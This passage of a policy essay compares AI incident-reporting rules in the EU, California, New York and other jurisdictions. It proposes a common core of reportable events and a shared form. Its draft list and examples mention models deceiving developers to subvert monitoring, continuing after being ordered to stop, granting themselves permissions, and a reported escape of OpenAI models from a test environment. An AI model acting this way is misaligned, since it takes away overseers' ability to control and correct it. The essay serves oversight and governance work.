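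FIRE defines an "operational incident" broadly, as an event that harms an organization's operations and prompts a response. It sets no deadlines, and it leaves each regulator to choose which of these incidents a bank must report. AI regulators could likewise share a broad definition of "AI incident" and each choose which incidents companies must report. They would find it easier to agree on the definition if no company's legal duties depended on it.

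No regulator has to adopt FIRE, and those that do can use only part of it. They can also rename fields as long as the meaning stays equivalent. This flexibility helped the board finish quickly, but it limits what companies gain. GFMA (2024), an association of large financial firms, pointed out that a bank would have to keep its existing processes for countries that didn't adopt FIRE and build new ones for those that did. GFMA was encouraged by the Bank of England's plan for a reporting template that would be as compatible as possible with FIRE.

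Even if no regulator adopted FIRE, a bank could match each country's requirements to the 87 fields and use the matches to translate between them, a use the Financial Stability Board mentions. The board plans a workshop in 2027 to review how FIRE has worked in practice. FIRE is good evidence that regulators can design a common form in under two years, but it is too early to know whether the form will save companies much work.

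### Which of these conditions exist for AI

Frontier AI already meets one of the most important conditions for shared definitions. A few companies must report to many authorities, so they would benefit from agreement much as drug companies and banks do. The authorities would benefit too, because a dangerous model can cause harm in several countries on the same day.

AI lacks the settled vocabulary that drug regulators had before they wrote E2A. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They offered a working definition that includes near misses, but didn't suggest that regulators could use it unchanged. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU, California and New York laws and finds that none defines the word "incident"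 on its own.

AI incidents are also harder to count than drug reactions or air accidents. A report under E2A needs an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, an identifiable source and a qualifying event, and an air accident involves a particular aircraft. But an AI model may run in thousands of products at once, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether the same failure in many deployments is one incident or many. If a hiring model rejects qualified women at 300 companies, one authority might record one incident and another 300. Their totals would not be comparable even if they shared a definition of "serious". A common form could solve much of this problem by giving every report two reference numbers, one for the underlying fault and one for the event.

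The authorities' purposes overlap less than those of drug or aviation regulators. The state laws deal almost entirely with catastrophes and events that might lead to them, while the EU also collects reports of discrimination and unsafe products. A single definition would require the EU to stop collecting most of its reports or the states to start collecting reports their laws were never meant to cover. Neither change is likely soon, and neither would clearly be an improvement.

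Legal procedure makes a single definition even harder to achieve. Drug regulators could agree on a guideline and then revise many of their own rules to match, but most AI definitions are in statutes, which officials can't change by agreeing on new wording. The officials also have no obvious place to negotiate. The OECD's members are national governments, which leaves out the state offices that will receive reports from frontier developers.

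A common form faces fewer obstacles, though the existing templates differ. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template focuses on identifying the product, while the OECD's gives more weight to how people were using the system and how much autonomy it had. A template from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes technical documents about the model and its data. Some smaller gaps would still prevent a reliable comparison. The Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define it, so one company could enter the day it fixed the software and another the day the harm stopped.

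Designers of a common AI incident form could test it on real events before publishing it, as the banks did. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face would be a good first case. Officials from the AI Office, California and New York could each fill in the draft form from the same facts, then compare their answers. Any field with three different answers would need a better definition.

### What developers, legislators and researchers want

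Developers generally want one standard. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has argued for a common framework that starts in the states and becomes federal policy. Uniform rules would help most in the first days of an emergency, when the engineers who understand the problem also have to explain it to five authorities. But a uniform standard can still be weak, as is the definition that California narrowed after industry opposition and New York then copied.

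A federal standard wouldn't have to be weak. The FRONTIER Act, identified as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), has a broader definition than the state laws, though it would stop states from going further. Congress has moved slowly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

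Some legislators fear that a common standard would settle at the level of the weakest law, and their experience in New York gives them a reason. Governor Hochul's proposal gave developers 15 days to report and covered only incidents that had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators restored the 72-hour deadline and extended the duty to incidents that a developer reasonably believes have occurred. A sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, also mentions wider access to incident reports and a dedicated office paid for by developers' fees.

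New York's legislators therefore lost the argument over the definition but won several others. The compromise shows that a state can share another's definition and still have a stricter law. It doesn't remove their main objection, because however short the deadline is, the law doesn't require a report of an event that the definition leaves out. A safety group raised a similar worry about Congress, complaining that the House's June draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", Roll Call reported.

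Researchers are divided on whether shared definitions are achievable. Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET in 2024, proposed a standardized American framework that would combine mandatory reports from organizations, voluntary reports, and reports from citizens. Their later CSET paper sets out standard components that could serve as a template, including the type of incident and the harm. They want organizations to report every incident, however minor, and near misses. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) also recommends standardized reporting.

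Dixon and Frase's approach would make it possible to see patterns that aren't visible in any single report. Software could do some of the sorting, but someone would still have to decide which reports need action that day.

Other researchers build the definition around one purpose. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a definition of an AI incident for national security and compares its scheme with incident rules in other security-critical industries. Under this scheme, a company would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, and a government agency would help change the company's security and safety procedures after an incident. An equality regulator that collects reports about discriminatory hiring software would have little use for most of this agency's reports, and vice versa. This is a convincing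 argument against a single definition for every purpose, but a much weaker one against a common core, since both agencies can add what they need.

The working group that Governor Newsom convened argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that a reporting system can reveal new sources of risk without regulators specifying the harms in advance. SB 53's closed list of four events gives up much of that advantage, because a developer that discovered a new kind of danger would have to report it only if it fit the list. The working group also thought that regulators could continuously adjust reporting requirements, which is difficult when the list is in a statute.

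Sidhu and colleagues welcome several ways of classifying incidents, because one scheme can record the cause and another the harm. But they say conflicting legal definitions cause friction, because these determine what companies must do, and governments will eventually have to reconcile them.

The AI Incident Database faced this problem on a small scale. By 2022 it had a backlog of reports that didn't meet its definition of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) added two categories: "issues", for potential harms, and "variants", for incidents that closely resemble a known one. The editors kept the original definition and no longer had to discard the other reports. The paper also notes that such tiers could suit different reporting requirements.

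### A draft common core

For frontier AI, a common core of reportable events would work better than a single definition, because the European and American laws already overlap on the worst events. The draft below takes three events from California's definition and one from the EU's code of practice. It takes its ordinary reporting deadline, and the point from which that deadline runs, from New York's law.

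A frontier developer must report within 72 hours of learning, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that one of these events has occurred:

1. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as California defines it, materializes and causes harm.
3. Outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.
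4. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, whether or not anyone is hurt.

If the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. A jurisdiction may require reports of other events or set shorter deadlines, but it must include all four events.

The next table shows whether current law requires a report of each event. The column for the EU's code applies to companies that have signed it and to models on the EU market. The last column assumes that the rules for high-risk systems have begun to apply and that no exception for other EU laws applies.

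| Core event | California and New York | EU code of practice | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control that injures or kills | Yes | Yes for a death or serious harm; no for a minor injury | The same, but only for a high-risk system |
| Catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Only if a high-risk system is involved |
| Deception of the developer | Yes | No | No |
| Theft of weights or unauthorized access | Only if it leads to death or bodily injury | Yes | Only if it leads to a listed harm through a high-risk system |

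A developer that reported every core event on time would report everything that California's and New York's current definitions cover. Illinois uses an almost identical definition and the same deadline, so reporting the core events should satisfy its law too. The core would go beyond all three laws by covering stolen weights even when no one has been hurt.

The core would satisfy only a small part of EU law, which would still require separate reports of the other harms on its list. The EU's two-day deadline for infrastructure disruption would also remain, and a report filed at 72 hours would miss it. If a developer lost control of a model and it destroyed part of a power grid and injured someone, the developer's report to the AI Office would be due a day before its ordinary deadline in New York.

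Each side would gain one early warning that the other already has. The American states would learn about stolen weights before anyone is injured, and the AI Office would learn about models that deceive their developers. This may make the core easier to negotiate than a text in which one side copies the other.

The EU could add deception by revising the code of practice instead of the AI Act, though the change would bind only the companies that signed the code. New York's office might be able to add stolen weights without new legislation, but California's legislature would have to amend SB 53. Developers would probably object that a theft without victims isn't yet an incident. Legislators could answer that a stolen model can't be recalled, so a warning is most useful in the first few days.

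The draft leaves "loss of control" undefined, as California does. A narrow definition could exclude events that the states now cover, and a broad one could make every software error reportable. Regulators could instead publish a list of examples, as American aviation rules do for serious incidents. The list might include a model that continues a task after its operator has ordered it to stop, or one that gives itself permissions nobody granted. The list would be easier to update than the core.

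The companion form would need nine fields: the seven items in the first report under the EU's code, plus the states' questions about why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer could send the same form to every authority, leaving blank anything it didn't yet know. New York would receive more detail than its law requires, so a developer worried about trade secrets could send the state a shorter version.

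The core wouldn't clearly cover the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which injured nobody and might not count as deception of the developer. Negotiators could add escapes from a test environment as a fifth event, but then every jurisdiction would have to accept something new. It would be better to agree on the four events first and revise the list every two or three years. ICAO has issued thirteen editions of Annex 13, and the first list of AI incidents is unlikely to last longer than the first list for aircraft did.

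An agency could publish a crosswalk within months, because it needs nobody else's consent. A common form might take about 18 months to develop, judging by FIRE, plus the time authorities need to adopt it. The core would probably take several years, since at least one legislature would have to act. A single definition for the EU and the American states isn't realistic while their laws serve such different purposes.

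Congress could enact the four events and preempt states from adding others, which would make the core a maximum rather than a minimum. Legislators who fear a weak national standard would then have good reason to oppose the core, even if they agreed with every item in it.
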